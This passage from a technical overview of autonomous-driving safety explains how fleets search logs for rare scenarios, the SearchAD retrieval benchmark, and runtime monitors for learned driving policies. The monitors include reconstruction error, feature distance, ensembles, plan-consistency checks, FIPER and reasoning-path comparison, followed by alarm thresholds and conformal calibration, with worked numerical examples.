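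ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), turns this into a test process for automated driving on limited-access highways. The developer sets safety objectives, specifies the space of relevant scenarios, identifies risk factors, derives tests that cover the space, runs them and evaluates the result. One annex covers constrained random testing to find unknown critical scenarios, and another covers whether traffic data are sufficient to set the ranges of the test parameters. The standard does not cover city streets, so a policy that drives in towns needs a separate argument for them.

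UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe in its intended use. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including the data used for training and testing. A developer could use coverage figures as evidence under either standard, but would still have to justify the list of situations or the feature space used to calculate them.

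### How a fleet looks for missing situations

A fleet can search for missing situations while customers drive. A typical procedure has six steps:

1. **Set triggers.** A *trigger* is a rule in the car's software that saves a recording when, for example, the driver brakes hard, a detector reports an animal or the car enters a chosen area.
2. **Compare plans in the background.** In shadow mode, the software saves moments when the policy's plan differs strongly from what the driver did.
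3. **Retrieve similar clips.** Engineers use one interesting recording, or a description of it, to search for others.
4. **Label the results.** People check what happened and whether the driver's action is a good example to copy.
5. **Retrain.** Engineers add the clips and record which data went into which version. Xu and colleagues, in their survey of training methods, recommend such records so that engineers can trace an improvement or a decline to the clips that they added or removed.
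6. **Retest.** The new version drives in held-out cases of the same kind, in closed loop, and repeats the older tests in case it has lost an ability.

Public accounts from car companies cover only parts of this. Tesla's release notes and the unofficial notes on Elluswamy's talk mention hard examples and automatic triggers, but neither gives the trigger conditions or an estimate of what the triggers miss. Wayve's figure of more than 70 countries measures coverage only by country and does not show how much rare driving the company recorded in each.

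Background comparison can record many harmless disagreements for each dangerous one. Suppose a fleet drives 10,000 hours by hand. The policy makes a dangerous plan once every 1,000 hours, but twice an hour it differs from the driver for a harmless reason, such as waiting behind a parked van that the driver passes at once. The software then saves about 20,000 recordings, of which 10 contain dangerous plans. At one minute per recording, reviewers spend about 33 hours for each dangerous plan they find. A stricter threshold for saving recordings reduces the work but misses small differences that matter, such as passing a cyclist with 30 centimetres less room.

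Background comparison can find external shifts in places where people drive, but it reveals little about self-induced shift because the human keeps the car on course.

### Searching for rare clips: the SearchAD benchmark

Retrieval often relies on the same kind of feature space as the distance measure. Embacher and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University of Applied Sciences built a benchmark to test retrieval. They combined 423,798 frames from 11 public driving datasets and had people search every frame for 90 rare classes, such as donkeys, firefighters and people on crutches. The work took eight months and averaged more than a minute per image. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 frames with public labels. Mostipak, who works for the data-tool company Voxel51, reports in *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving* that donkeys appear in only 9 of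 those frames.

Each search method received either a text description or five example images and ranked all the test frames by similarity. To score a ranking, one takes each relevant frame, calculates what share of the results up to that point is relevant, and averages these shares. If a class has three relevant frames and they come at ranks 1, 10 and 100, the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{1}+\tfrac{2}{10}+\tfrac{3}{100}\right)=41\%.$$

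NARADIO, the best method without further training, averaged 14.3% over the 90 classes when searching by text and 8.3% when searching by example images. For a class with 100 relevant frames, the top 100 results of NARADIO's text search would typically include about 18 of them. Training another network, BLIP2, on SearchAD's labels raised its text search score from 9.1% to 12.1%. Embacher and colleagues excluded frames in which the object covered fewer than 50 pixels, so these scores leave out the smallest objects.

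NARADIO is a variant of the RADIO network. RADIO's search uses one list of numbers for the whole image, while NARADIO's uses a separate list for each of 4,096 image patches. This difference helps explain why a search in feature space can miss a mattress.

| Text search | All classes | Objects such as balls and carts | Scenes such as fog and snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIO, whole image | 9.5% | 7.2% | 22.3% |
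| NARADIO, patches | 14.3% | 14.1% | 15.4% |

Patch features help with small objects but do worse on conditions that affect the whole scene. In some searches for fog, NARADIO returned dirty windscreens. A company that measures coverage by distance may therefore need both patch and whole-image features.

Retrieval with a low score can still be useful, because a person who checks the first thousand results may still find most of the donkeys. The benchmark also tests retrieval on single frames, while a fleet operator can search video, steering and speed together. Its class frequencies don't carry over to ordinary driving. Embacher and colleagues did not filter the frames they took, but some of the source datasets concentrate on difficult conditions, such as ACDC, which covers fog, rain, snow and night driving.

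### Failures that no trigger picks up

Every trigger depends on something a person thought to describe or the car's software already measures. Embacher and colleagues warn that selecting scenes by predefined classes can discard the hardest examples, and that restoring them later requires labelling again. A list of objects also misses common objects in unusual arrangements. For example, a label search that can find wheelchairs can single out one that has tipped over only if somebody created a label for that.

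Scores that rank clips automatically have a related blind spot. Xu and colleagues summarise the usual ingredients in one formula for the value of a scenario $s$:

$$V(s)=w_rR(s)+w_uU(s\mid\theta)+w_dD(s\mid\mathcal D_{\text{train}}).$$

$R$ is the physical risk, $U$ the model's uncertainty, $D$ the distance from the training data, and the $w$'s are weights. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and each ingredient ranging from 0 to 1, a near miss with a cyclist rated 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 scores 0.63. But if the policy is driving and the car passes over a flattened mattress that the software never detected, all three ratings can be low. The calculated risk is low because the software recorded no obstacle, the model's uncertainty is low, and the clip looks like an empty motorway. At 0.1 for each ingredient, the clip scores 0.10, about the same as ordinary driving, so nobody reviews it.

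A better uncertainty estimate would help only with failures that make the policy uncertain. In Dimlioglu and colleagues' experiment, choosing the least certain clips produced a worse policy than choosing clips at random. Anomaly scores computed in the car can serve as additional triggers, but they miss any situation that the network computing them scores as normal.

Background comparison is stronger because it checks the policy's plan against what a human driver does. If the driver steers around the mattress and the policy plans to go straight on, the software records the moment, however confident the policy is. It records nothing if both make the same mistake, such as driving too fast in fog. Once the policy is in control, there is no human action to compare with its plan.

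### Random audits and human interventions

In a random audit, people review randomly chosen clips that no trigger selected. The audit doesn't depend on assumptions about how software can recognize a failure, and it can measure how much the triggers miss. If reviewers find no failures in 3,000 such clips, the failure rate among clips without a trigger is probably below 1 in 1,000, so a million of them could still contain up to 1,000 failures.

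Audits need a very large number of clips to find very rare failures. If one 20-second clip in 100,000 contains a failure, or one every 556 hours of driving, an audit of 1,000 clips has about a 1% chance of including one. A 95% chance requires 300,000 clips, which take 5,000 hours to review at a minute each. Auditors can improve these odds by sampling fog or rare pairs of conditions more heavily, as long as they weight the results back to the real mix of driving. Because a recording of a person driving well doesn't show whether the policy is bad, auditors also have to inspect the policy's plan beside the recording or run the policy in a reconstruction of the scene.

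Interventions take less effort to collect, because a supervising driver is already watching the road. She can notice a mattress that no sensor reported, and her takeover triggers a recording without any measure of confidence. ISO 34502 defines a hazardous scenario as one in which harm occurs unless something other than the automated system prevents it. A successful takeover can therefore be evidence of a hazard, unless a simulation shows that no harm would have followed without it.

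But a driver can only correct what she notices in time. A car that goes too fast through fog may feel normal to her if the road ahead happens to be empty. Drivers may also watch less closely as a system improves, and interventions would then fall faster than failures. Cars without a supervising driver produce no interventions, so their developers have to rely more on simulation, audits and crash reports.

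Comparing what triggers and drivers find gives a rough estimate of what both miss. Suppose triggers that don't depend on takeovers find 60 dangerous events in a month, drivers take over in 40, and 24 events are in both groups. The triggers found 24 of the drivers' 40 events, or 60%. If they also found 60% of all events, there were 100 in total, and triggers and drivers together found 76 and missed 24. Biologists use this method, *capture–recapture*, to count animals. It assumes that drivers and triggers detect events independently. A sudden swerve is likely to be detected by both, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. The estimate also leaves out failures that neither could ever detect.

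## Detecting unfamiliar situations while the car is driving

Searching the logs can help improve the next version of the policy, but it finds failures too late to help the car that encountered them. A *runtime monitor* is a separate check that runs while the car drives and raises an alarm when the policy may be unreliable. Most monitors compute a score from the camera images, the policy's internal values or its planned path, and raise the alarm when the score passes a threshold.

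### Why the policy's own confidence is a poor alarm

A policy that chooses among manoeuvres already gives each one a probability, so the simplest alarm would go off whenever the highest probability is low. This can work on familiar roads, because the logarithmic loss rewards a policy for spreading its probability across manoeuvres where drivers acted differently from one another. But nothing in that loss pushes the highest probability down on inputs that the logs don't contain.

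Suppose a tiny policy decides whether to drive on from a single number $x$, which measures how open the road ahead looks. In the logs, $x$ stays between $-1$ and 1, and training has produced the rule

$$p(\text{drive on})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}} .$$

An open road with $x=1$ gives a probability of 88%. When low sun washes out the image of a busy junction, $x$ jumps to 3 and the probability rises to 99.8%. The policy is most confident on an input unlike anything it trained on. Large networks don't always extrapolate like this, but their training doesn't prevent it.

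Engineers can rescale the probabilities until they match success rates on held-out logs, for instance by replacing $2x$ with $1.5x$. The washed-out image still gets a higher confidence than any logged frame, because rescaling doesn't change how the inputs rank by confidence.

A policy that outputs a path can also predict a margin of error for each point. *ELLIPSE* (Dong, Chung and colleagues, 2026) explains that the network learns this margin from its errors on familiar data. On unfamiliar input, the path can be badly wrong while the margin stays small.

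### Design conditions, unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Researchers have built monitors to detect quite different things. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort them by the question they answer, using runway detection for landing aircraft as their example:

- **Is the system outside its operational design domain?** The monitor compares conditions such as weather, speed and location with a written list.
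- **Is the input unusual?** The monitor compares the input with the training data.
- **Is the output wrong?** The monitor looks for inputs on which this particular model can't perform acceptably, whether or not they resemble the training data.

For a car, the answers can differ in every direction:

| Situation | Outside design conditions? | Unusual input? | Wrong output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bright pink car ahead; the policy keeps its distance | No | Yes | No |
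| A familiar-looking road printed on a wall; the policy drives on | No | Hardly, to a camera | Yes |
| An ordinary green light; the policy never pulls away | No | No | Yes |
| A clear motorway, with a policy approved only for towns but trained on both; it drives well | Yes | No | No |

A monitor for unusual inputs would raise a false alarm at the pink car and could fail to raise one at the wall. A list of design conditions would not help in either case.

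Studies usually score a monitor by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. Interpreting the result requires knowing which cases count as positive. *Forecasting the Past* (2026), which detects shifts for networks that predict traffic, counts drives in unseen cities, rain, sleet or snow as positive in one test, and manoeuvres removed from training in another. A separate simulator test measures whether the method detects failures of a planning policy. This needs its own test because a monitor could recognise every snowy drive without identifying the ones the policy handles badly.

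### Input reconstruction error

An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. Engineers train it on ordinary driving. Because the list is short, the network can rebuild well only the kinds of image it has practised on, so a large error suggests an unusual input. With $E$ for the compressing half, $D$ for the rebuilding half and $P$ for the number of pixel values in the image $x$, the score is

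$$e(x)=\frac{1}{P}\,\lVert x-D(E(x))\rVert^2 .$$

Averaging the error over the whole image works best for detecting changes that affect the whole image, such as fog or a dirty lens. A small object has little effect on the average. If a mattress covers 0.5% of the image and the error there is ten times the usual, the score rises by only 4.5%. Ordinary rain could raise it far more, even if the policy drives well in rain.

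In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) adapted SelfOracle, a monitor of this type from 2020, to Alpamayo 1.5 in the AlpaSim simulator. They trained it on about 126,000 images and tested it on 100 planned paths, 9 of which human reviewers had judged unsafe. A simple autoencoder flagged 3 of the 9 unsafe paths and 16 of the 91 safe ones. A second type of autoencoder flagged none of the unsafe paths and 3 of the safe ones. Of 15 unsafe paths from more hazardous scenes, the simple autoencoder flagged 1 and the second type flagged 2.

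These results are poor even though the simulator may have helped SelfOracle. AlpaSim's images get worse when the car leaves the recorded path, which raises the reconstruction error, whereas a real camera's images don't degrade this way. But Yu and colleagues used their own adaptation of SelfOracle, so it might do better in its original setting. The method needs one additional network that processes every frame.

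### Distance in feature space

The distance in feature space that engineers use to measure coverage can also serve as an alarm score, since the driving network computes the features anyway. Comparing each frame with millions of stored clips would be slow. Engineers therefore group the stored features into clusters with centres $c_1,\dots,c_K$ and use the distance to the nearest one:

$$d(x)=\min_k\lVert z(x)-c_k\rVert,$$

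where $z(x)$ is the feature vector of the current input. With 64 clusters, the monitor needs only 64 short calculations per frame.

A smoother version fits a probability density to the stored features and uses $-\log p(z)$ as the score. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested this on LaneSegNet, a network that draws a map of the lanes from camera images. The score's AUROC for predicting frames with large map errors was 0.729 with features arranged as a view from above, and 0.636 with features averaged over each camera image. Averaging discards the position of everything in the image, which probably explains some of the difference.

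Feature distance ignores many changes in colour and texture if the driving network has learned to ignore them. But it also misses anything that barely changes the features, such as the mattress in the coverage example. False alarms are also common. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, used the cluster method on imitation-trained robots that handle objects, and it raised an alarm in 76% of successful runs.

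### Random network distillation

Random network distillation replaces the stored clips with two small networks. The target network $g$ gets random weights, which never change. Engineers train the predictor network $f$ to reproduce the target's output on familiar inputs, and the monitor then measures how far apart the two outputs are:

$$s(x)=\lVert f(z(x))-g(z(x))\rVert .$$

The target network's output is meaningless except as something for the predictor to match. The predictor is trained to match it only on the training inputs, so the two networks usually disagree on new inputs, though this isn't guaranteed.

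Römer and colleagues apply both networks to the robot policy's features and train the predictor on 10 to 50 successful runs. A policy can often handle a single odd frame, so their monitor sums the score over a window of recent steps.

The score takes little time to compute. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, measured 0.25 milliseconds per step on a workstation graphics card, also for a robot arm. When they trained the monitor on all six tasks, it distinguished failed from successful runs with an AUROC of 0.874. When they trained it on three tasks and tested it on the other three, the AUROC fell to 0.661. The policy had trained on ten tasks, so the test tasks were probably new only to the monitor. A fleet operator could create the same problem by training a monitor on a small sample of the logs. The monitor would then flag many situations as unfamiliar even though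 the policy's training data covers them well.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Training on the driving logs makes the networks agree on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones, so disagreement suggests that the logs contained too little information to determine what the car should do.

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, applied this to imitation-trained driving policies. Each network $k$ gives a likelihood $q_k(y\mid x)$ that a human expert would drive path $y$ in situation $x$. The monitor's score is the variance of the logarithms:

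$$u(y)=\operatorname{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y\mid x)\big].$$

The same values can also change the plan. Leaving aside a term for reaching the destination, the car takes the path that looks best according to its harshest critic in the ensemble:

$$y^*=\arg\max_y\ \min_k\ \log q_k(y\mid x).$$

With invented values for three networks and two paths:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst | Variance |
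|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | −1 | −2 | −12 | −5.0 | −12 | 24.7 |
| Slow down | −5 | −6 | −5 | −5.3 | −6 | 0.2 |

The car drives on if it takes the average, but slows down under the worst-case rule. If it used only network 1, it would also drive on, and nothing would trigger an alarm.

On the public nuScenes recordings from Boston, the worst-case rule reduced the average distance from the human path to 3.29 metres, compared with 3.39 for averaging and 3.64 for a single network. This open-loop result on ordinary held-out scenes shows that an ensemble plans somewhat better, but not that it can warn of danger. To test warnings, Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a set of unfamiliar driving scenes in simulation, and measured whether disagreement among the networks rose when the car committed infractions. They claim that the method can detect and recover from "some distribution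 shifts" and that it outperformed the earlier methods they tested. In a second version, the car asks a human driver for help when the disagreement is too large and learns from the answer.

An ensemble can't detect a mistake that all its members share. If every network has learned to keep the car still whenever its speed is zero, they will all agree on staying stopped when the light turns green. Different starting weights make the networks differ somewhat, as in Codevilla and colleagues' training runs, but no one controls how they differ.

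Computing time grows with the number of networks. If one driving network takes 40 milliseconds per plan, five take 200 milliseconds on the same chip. That is too slow for a car that replans every 100 milliseconds.

### Cheaper estimates after Filos

Many later researchers have tried to produce a similar warning with less computation. Römer and colleagues cite research in which random network distillation estimated uncertainty better than ensembles did. Dong and colleagues train a single network to output each point of the path and its uncertainty in one pass.

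Their network, ELLIPSE, plans a path for a stair-climbing robot from laser scans. For each point it outputs a best estimate $\hat\mu$ and a matrix $S$ that describes an ellipse of uncertainty around it. If the right point is $w$, then

$$r^2=(w-\hat\mu)^{\top}S^{-1}(w-\hat\mu)$$

measures the error relative to the predicted uncertainty. If the ellipse implies about 10 centimetres in each direction and the estimate is 50 centimetres off, $r$ is 5, and the network was far too confident. Dong and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence in their own test data, although the uncertainties had matched the errors in training.

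To prepare the network for its own drift, they compute what the laser would have measured from positions beside the demonstrated path and train the network to return from there, much as Bansal and colleagues did with shifted driving logs. For new staircases, they check the ellipses against separate recordings. If the ellipse that should contain the right point 90% of the time contains it only 70% of the time, they enlarge it.

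ELLIPSE reportedly improved both the robot's success rate and the share of correct points that fell inside the ellipses. But the enlargement of the ellipses is correct only if errors in use are about as large as errors in the separate recordings, and a new situation can change the size of the errors. The enlargement also preserves the ranking of the original predictions, as rescaled confidence does, so a point to which the network wrongly assigns high certainty still ranks as more certain than most others. The method may suit cars because it needs only one pass through the network, but it was tested on a staircase, without traffic.

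### Consistency of successive plans

A driving policy plans several seconds ahead and then plans again a moment later, so most of each new plan covers the same seconds as the last one. Let $p_t(\tau)$ be the position that the plan made at time $t$ gives for a later time $\tau$. If the policy replans after $h$ seconds and the two plans share $m$ points in time, their average disagreement is

$$c_t=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\tau}\lVert p_t(\tau)-p_{t+h}(\tau)\rVert .$$

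If one plan passes a parked van and the next stops behind it, $c_t$ can be several metres. If the policy's plan keeps changing like this, the situation may be unlike those in its training data.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that extends this idea to robot policies that can produce many different plans for the same input. At each step, Sentinel samples a set of action sequences, measures the statistical distance between the overlapping parts of the old and new sets, and adds up these distances over the run. This component, called STAC, detects erratic behaviour but not a policy that is consistently wrong. A car heading for the printed wall would make nearly the same plan every time, so its score would stay close to zero. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model, a network that can answer questions about images,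 to check whether the robot is making progress.

A sensible decision can look inconsistent too. Suppose half the sampled plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. Once the policy commits to the left, all the new plans go left, so the distance between the earlier and later plans is large although nothing is wrong. Römer and colleagues believe this explains why STAC did badly on tasks with several good solutions. Its accuracy was 0.88 when a robot pushed a chair, but only 0.48 when a robot sorted blocks, where guessing would give 0.5.

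Bhardwaj and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.477 for STAC on their tasks, slightly worse than guessing. Both results come from other researchers running STAC alone, without Sentinel's progress check. Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced that kind of check with a simple calculation that estimates how much of the task remains from the policy's internal values, which gave an AUROC of 0.788 in simulation. This approach is hard to transfer to driving because a car correctly waiting at a red light makes no progress.

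### FIPER: unusual input and uncertain action together

Römer and colleagues designed their monitor, FIPER, around the fact that an unusual input doesn't always lead to a wrong output. It raises an alarm only if both the recent inputs are unusual, as measured by random network distillation, and the policy's sampled actions are scattered.

To measure scatter, FIPER samples between 30 and 256 action sequences, divides the space of possible positions into cells, and calculates the entropy for each future step:

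$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of samples in cell $c$. It then adds up the entropies over the planned steps. Entropy works better than variance here because several good options don't count as much uncertainty. If half the samples pass an obstacle 2 metres to the left and half 2 metres to the right, the variance is 4 square metres and the entropy is 1 bit. If the samples spread evenly over the 4 metres in between, including straight into the obstacle, the variance falls to about 1.3, but the entropy over eight half-metre cells rises to 3 bits.

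The tests covered five tasks, three in simulation and two with real robots: sorting blocks, stacking blocks, pushing a T-shaped object, folding a rope and pushing a chair. None involved driving. Accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs with an alarm and the share of successful runs without one. Detection time is measured as a fraction of the longest possible run.

| Monitor | Accuracy | Detection time |
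|---|---|---|
| Distance to feature clusters | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Random network distillation | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| STAC | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Entropy of actions | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| FIPER | 0.78 | 0.30 |

The cluster method looks fast only because it raises an alarm in most runs, whether they succeed or fail. FIPER caught 91% of the failed runs but also raised an alarm in 35% of the successful ones. That false alarm rate would make it unusable in a car, though a different threshold would change both figures.

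The detection time doesn't show whether an alarm came early enough to prevent the failure, because it measures time from the start of the run. A robot that drops a block can fail without hurting anyone. Each real-robot task had only 20 test runs.

Still, because FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are high, the pink car's unusual colour alone does not trigger one if the policy's plans agree on keeping a safe distance. FIPER therefore misses every failure in which either score stays low, including failures on familiar-looking inputs and confident but wrong actions on unfamiliar ones. Sampling so many plans also takes computing power, and many driving policies output only one path.

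In tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the entropy score alone had an AUROC of 0.793 when the monitor had been trained on all the tasks, and 0.843 on tasks missing from its training. Random network distillation fell to 0.661 on those missing tasks. An unfamiliar scene doesn't by itself make the policy's actions more spread out, which may be why the entropy score still worked on those tasks.

### Checking the planned path against predicted traffic

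All the scores so far depend on signs of unfamiliarity or indecision. A separate program can instead check whether the planned path leads to a collision. It needs the position of every nearby road user $j$ and a prediction $q_j(\tau)$ of where that road user will be at each future time $\tau$. With $p(\tau)$ as the car's own planned position, the smallest gap is

$$d_{\min}=\min_{j,\tau}\lVert p(\tau)-q_j(\tau)\rVert .$$

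If the plan puts the car 20 metres ahead in two seconds, and a cyclist is predicted to be a metre from that point at that moment, the check raises an alarm, however confident the policy is. A real check also accounts for the size and direction of each vehicle. With 30 road users and 60 future moments, it calculates only 1,800 distances per plan. Obtaining the positions and predictions takes far more computation.

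*Argus* (2025) monitors end-to-end planners in this way and hands control to a fallback when it finds a hazard. *AutoAgent0* (2026) checks a recovery path before the car follows it, then keeps watching for new hazards during the manoeuvre. Waymo's separate onboard layer, which checks each planned path, serves a similar purpose.

The check cannot account for anything missing from its list of road users. If that list comes from the policy's own network, a single missed detection makes both the policy and the check fail. Separate sensors or detectors reduce that risk. At the printed wall, for example, raw laser distances could reveal an obstacle that the driving network misses. Wrong predictions also cause errors. If the check predicts that a pedestrian will stay on the pavement, it will approve a path that hits her when she steps out. The check also needs rules for hazards that aren't road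 users, such as kerbs and red lights.

The headway monitor that Yu and colleagues built is a cruder check that uses neither the predictions nor the plan. It raises an alarm if any road user is inside the area that the car could reach within two seconds. At 20 metres a second, this area is 40 metres long and widens by up to 6 metres on each side, so it can include parked cars and the next lane. The monitor flagged 4 of the 9 unsafe paths but also 33 of the 91 safe ones. A stronger check such as Argus might do better, but AlpaSim does not supply some of the information it needs, including the state of traffic lights.

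### Comparing stated reasoning with the path

Models such as Alpamayo generate text before they plan a path. For example, the text might be "change lane to the left because the car ahead is slow". The main experiment in *Drive the Thoughts* tests whether a monitor can use this text as a description of what the path should do and raise an alarm if the path does something else.

It can be hard to tell whether a planned path matches the text that accompanies it. In one example, Alpamayo's text described a nudge to the left to avoid a rubbish bin, but its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of where the car had been pointing, because the road curved right. Within the lane, the car did move left, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Yu and colleagues therefore give a language model the path both in raw coordinates and relative to the lane, and it scores how well the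 path matches the text from 1 to 5. Calculating the path relative to the lane requires a detailed map.

They collected 150 explanations and the accompanying paths from Alpamayo 1.5. In 50 cases, the explanation itself was unreliable, usually because it mentioned something the images did not support, such as a lead vehicle that was really in the next lane. Explanations were reliable in 40 of 52 cases of following another car, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes.

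People judged that the path did not match the text in 26 of the 100 cases with a reliable explanation. The best monitor caught 21 of these and wrongly flagged 4 of the other 74. The same language model caught 18 and wrongly flagged 15 when given only raw coordinates.

A mismatch between a path and its explanation was also a sign of danger. Of the 9 unsafe paths, 7 did not match their explanation, and the monitor with the best detection rate in that experiment flagged all 7. It also flagged 18 of the 91 safe paths. The sample of unsafe paths is very small.

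The result also makes the method look better than it is, because people had first removed the unreliable explanations, which a monitor in a car would have to do by itself. Of the 17 unsafe paths in the full set of 150, 8 came with an unreliable explanation and were therefore left out of the test. If the model wrongly describes a lane as clear and then drives into it, its text and path agree, so the method would miss the error.

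The time each check takes is another obstacle. Alpamayo makes a new plan every tenth of a second, while one of the language models needed 3.75 seconds per check and another needed 30.5. At 20 metres a second, a car covers 75 metres in 3.75 seconds. A model that only chooses a score, without writing text, took 0.10 seconds over an internet connection, but it wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 matching paths.

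### How much internal access adds

Several of these monitors use the driving network's internal values, which outsiders usually can't access. Advani and colleagues tested how much this access improves failure prediction for VAD, the end-to-end network that still planned fairly well with blank camera images. They counted a plan as a failure if its average distance from the human path was more than 2 metres. A small network trained to predict these failures from 512 of VAD's internal values reached an AUROC of 0.868.

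A monitor without access to the internal values did better, scoring 0.924 from 24 numbers that describe the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path. Adding the 512 internal values brought no statistically clear improvement. The result was similar for the lane-mapping network, where monitoring its internal values scored 0.780 and monitoring its output scored 0.825.

Speed probably explains part of the high score, because a fast car gets further from the human path for the same relative error. The definition of failure also uses the planned path, so Advani and colleagues repeated the test with failures that depend on information the simple monitor did not have, such as closeness to other road users or contact with the road's edge. The internal values again gave no clear improvement.

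Both kinds of monitor learned from labelled failures in the same collection of recordings used to test them. They can recognise failures like those they trained on, but their scores are little evidence that they would detect a blocked road or a mattress that no recording contains. A supplier whose monitor uses the network's internals should at least show that it outperforms one built from speed, command and planned path in situations that neither monitor trained on.

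## Setting the alarm threshold and choosing the response

Engineers have to decide how high a monitor's score must be before the car reacts. A lower threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the car does after each one.

### Why almost every alarm is false

Suppose a monitor checks once a second and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of checks during safe driving. An hour has 3,600 checks, so the car gets 3.6 false alarms an hour. If a dangerous episode comes once in 1,000 hours and the monitor catches 95% of them, 1,000 hours contain about 3,600 false alarms and 0.95 real ones:

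$$P(\text{danger}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.95}{0.95+3600}\approx\frac{1}{3800}.$$

Someone who drives an hour a day would get three or four false alarms a day and a real one about every three years. A better detection rate would barely help, since even if the monitor caught every dangerous episode, only one alarm in 3,601 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in about 3.8 million checks.

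False alarms usually come in clusters, because one second of driving is much like the next. If each cluster lasts ten checks, the driver notices 0.36 separate alarms an hour, of which about one in 380 is real.

Engineers could require three high scores in a row before raising an alarm. If checks were independent, false alarms would occur about once in 280,000 hours. But if a false high score has an 80% chance of being followed by another, false alarms would still occur about every two hours. The rule also delays each real alarm by two seconds, during which a car moving at 20 metres a second travels 40 metres.

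### Conformal calibration

*Conformal calibration* chooses a threshold from recorded scores so that the false-alarm rate has a known limit. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses a simple version for two-armed robots. For a car, it would work like this:

1. Let the policy drive $n$ trips on which nothing goes wrong.
2. Record the highest monitor score of each trip.
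3. Sort these $n$ values from low to high and use the one at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable share of safe trips with a false alarm.

With 99 trips and $\alpha=5\%$, the threshold is the 95th smallest value. If the next safe trip comes from the same mix of driving, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds for any distribution of the scores.

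For a car, false alarms on 5% of trips are still far too many. If trips last ten minutes, that is 0.3 false alarms an hour, and about one alarm in 320 is real. A limit of one false alarm per 1,000 hours requires $\alpha=1/6000$ and therefore at least 5,999 calibration trips, or about 1,000 hours of driving. A large fleet can collect that many trips quickly, but engineers have to repeat the calibration whenever a new version of the policy or monitor changes the scores.

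Some researchers let the threshold vary during a run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), another robot study, uses 30% of the calibration runs to find the average score at each moment and the other 70% to measure how far normal runs rise above it. This suits a robot that repeats one task, but the tenth second of one car journey has little in common with the tenth second of another. Even for robots, *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps the threshold constant, because unfamiliar conditions can change how fast the robot works.

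The guarantee limits only false alarms, so a monitor that outputs random numbers would meet it while catching almost no failures. The guaranteed rate is also an average over all trips. If 98% of trips are in clear weather with a 4% false-alarm rate and 2% are in snow with a 54% rate, the overall rate is 5%, but drivers in snow will soon ignore the monitor.

Most importantly, the calibration trips and future trips must be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. *Foundational World Models* warns that changed surroundings, worn hardware and drifting sensors break this condition. For example, suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the threshold gives a false alarm in 0.1% of checks. If rain raises all scores by one standard deviation, the rate rises to 1.8%, or 66 false alarms an hour. If darkness lowers them by the same amount, false alarms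 nearly disappear, but the monitor also misses more failures.

The guarantee therefore doesn't cover external shift, one of the main reasons to have a monitor. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty* acknowledges this limit and measures performance under shift separately.

The policy's own errors can break the condition too. To save effort, Agia calibrated a monitor on the human demonstrations used to train a robot policy. The monitor then flagged successful runs as failures because the policy reached states absent from the demonstrations. Human-driven fleet logs would probably cause the same problem, so calibration requires trips that the policy drove. Agia also advises leaving out runs that succeeded in an unacceptable way. If the calibration set includes trips on which the car passed cyclists too closely, the monitor will treat such passes as normal.

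### Accumulating evidence over time

A threshold on single scores misses a long series of slightly raised ones. *Quickest change detection* is a branch of statistics for detecting changes in a data stream as soon as possible while keeping false alarms rare. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) applies it to networks that predict other vehicles' paths. Its monitor tracks the prediction error $e_t$, such as the average distance between the predicted and actual positions.

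These errors vary widely on ordinary roads. Guo and Su found that a model with two hidden states fitted them best. Errors are low in the state where traffic is predictable and high in the state where vehicles cut in, brake or disappear from view. The fitted probability of switching states at each step was 0.15 for cars following one another on a motorway and 0.91 in areas full of pedestrians. An alarm that went off at every large error would mostly be set off by normal city traffic.

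The monitor therefore compares patterns of errors. It looks at pairs of consecutive errors, $(e_{t-1},e_t)$, because "low, low, high, high" and "low, high, low, high" contain the same errors but reflect different traffic. It groups the pairs into blocks of 50 steps and measures the statistical distance $D_k$ between the pairs in block $k$ and those from normal driving. A running total adds up the evidence:

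$$W_k=\max\{0,\;W_{k-1}+D_k-\zeta\}.$$

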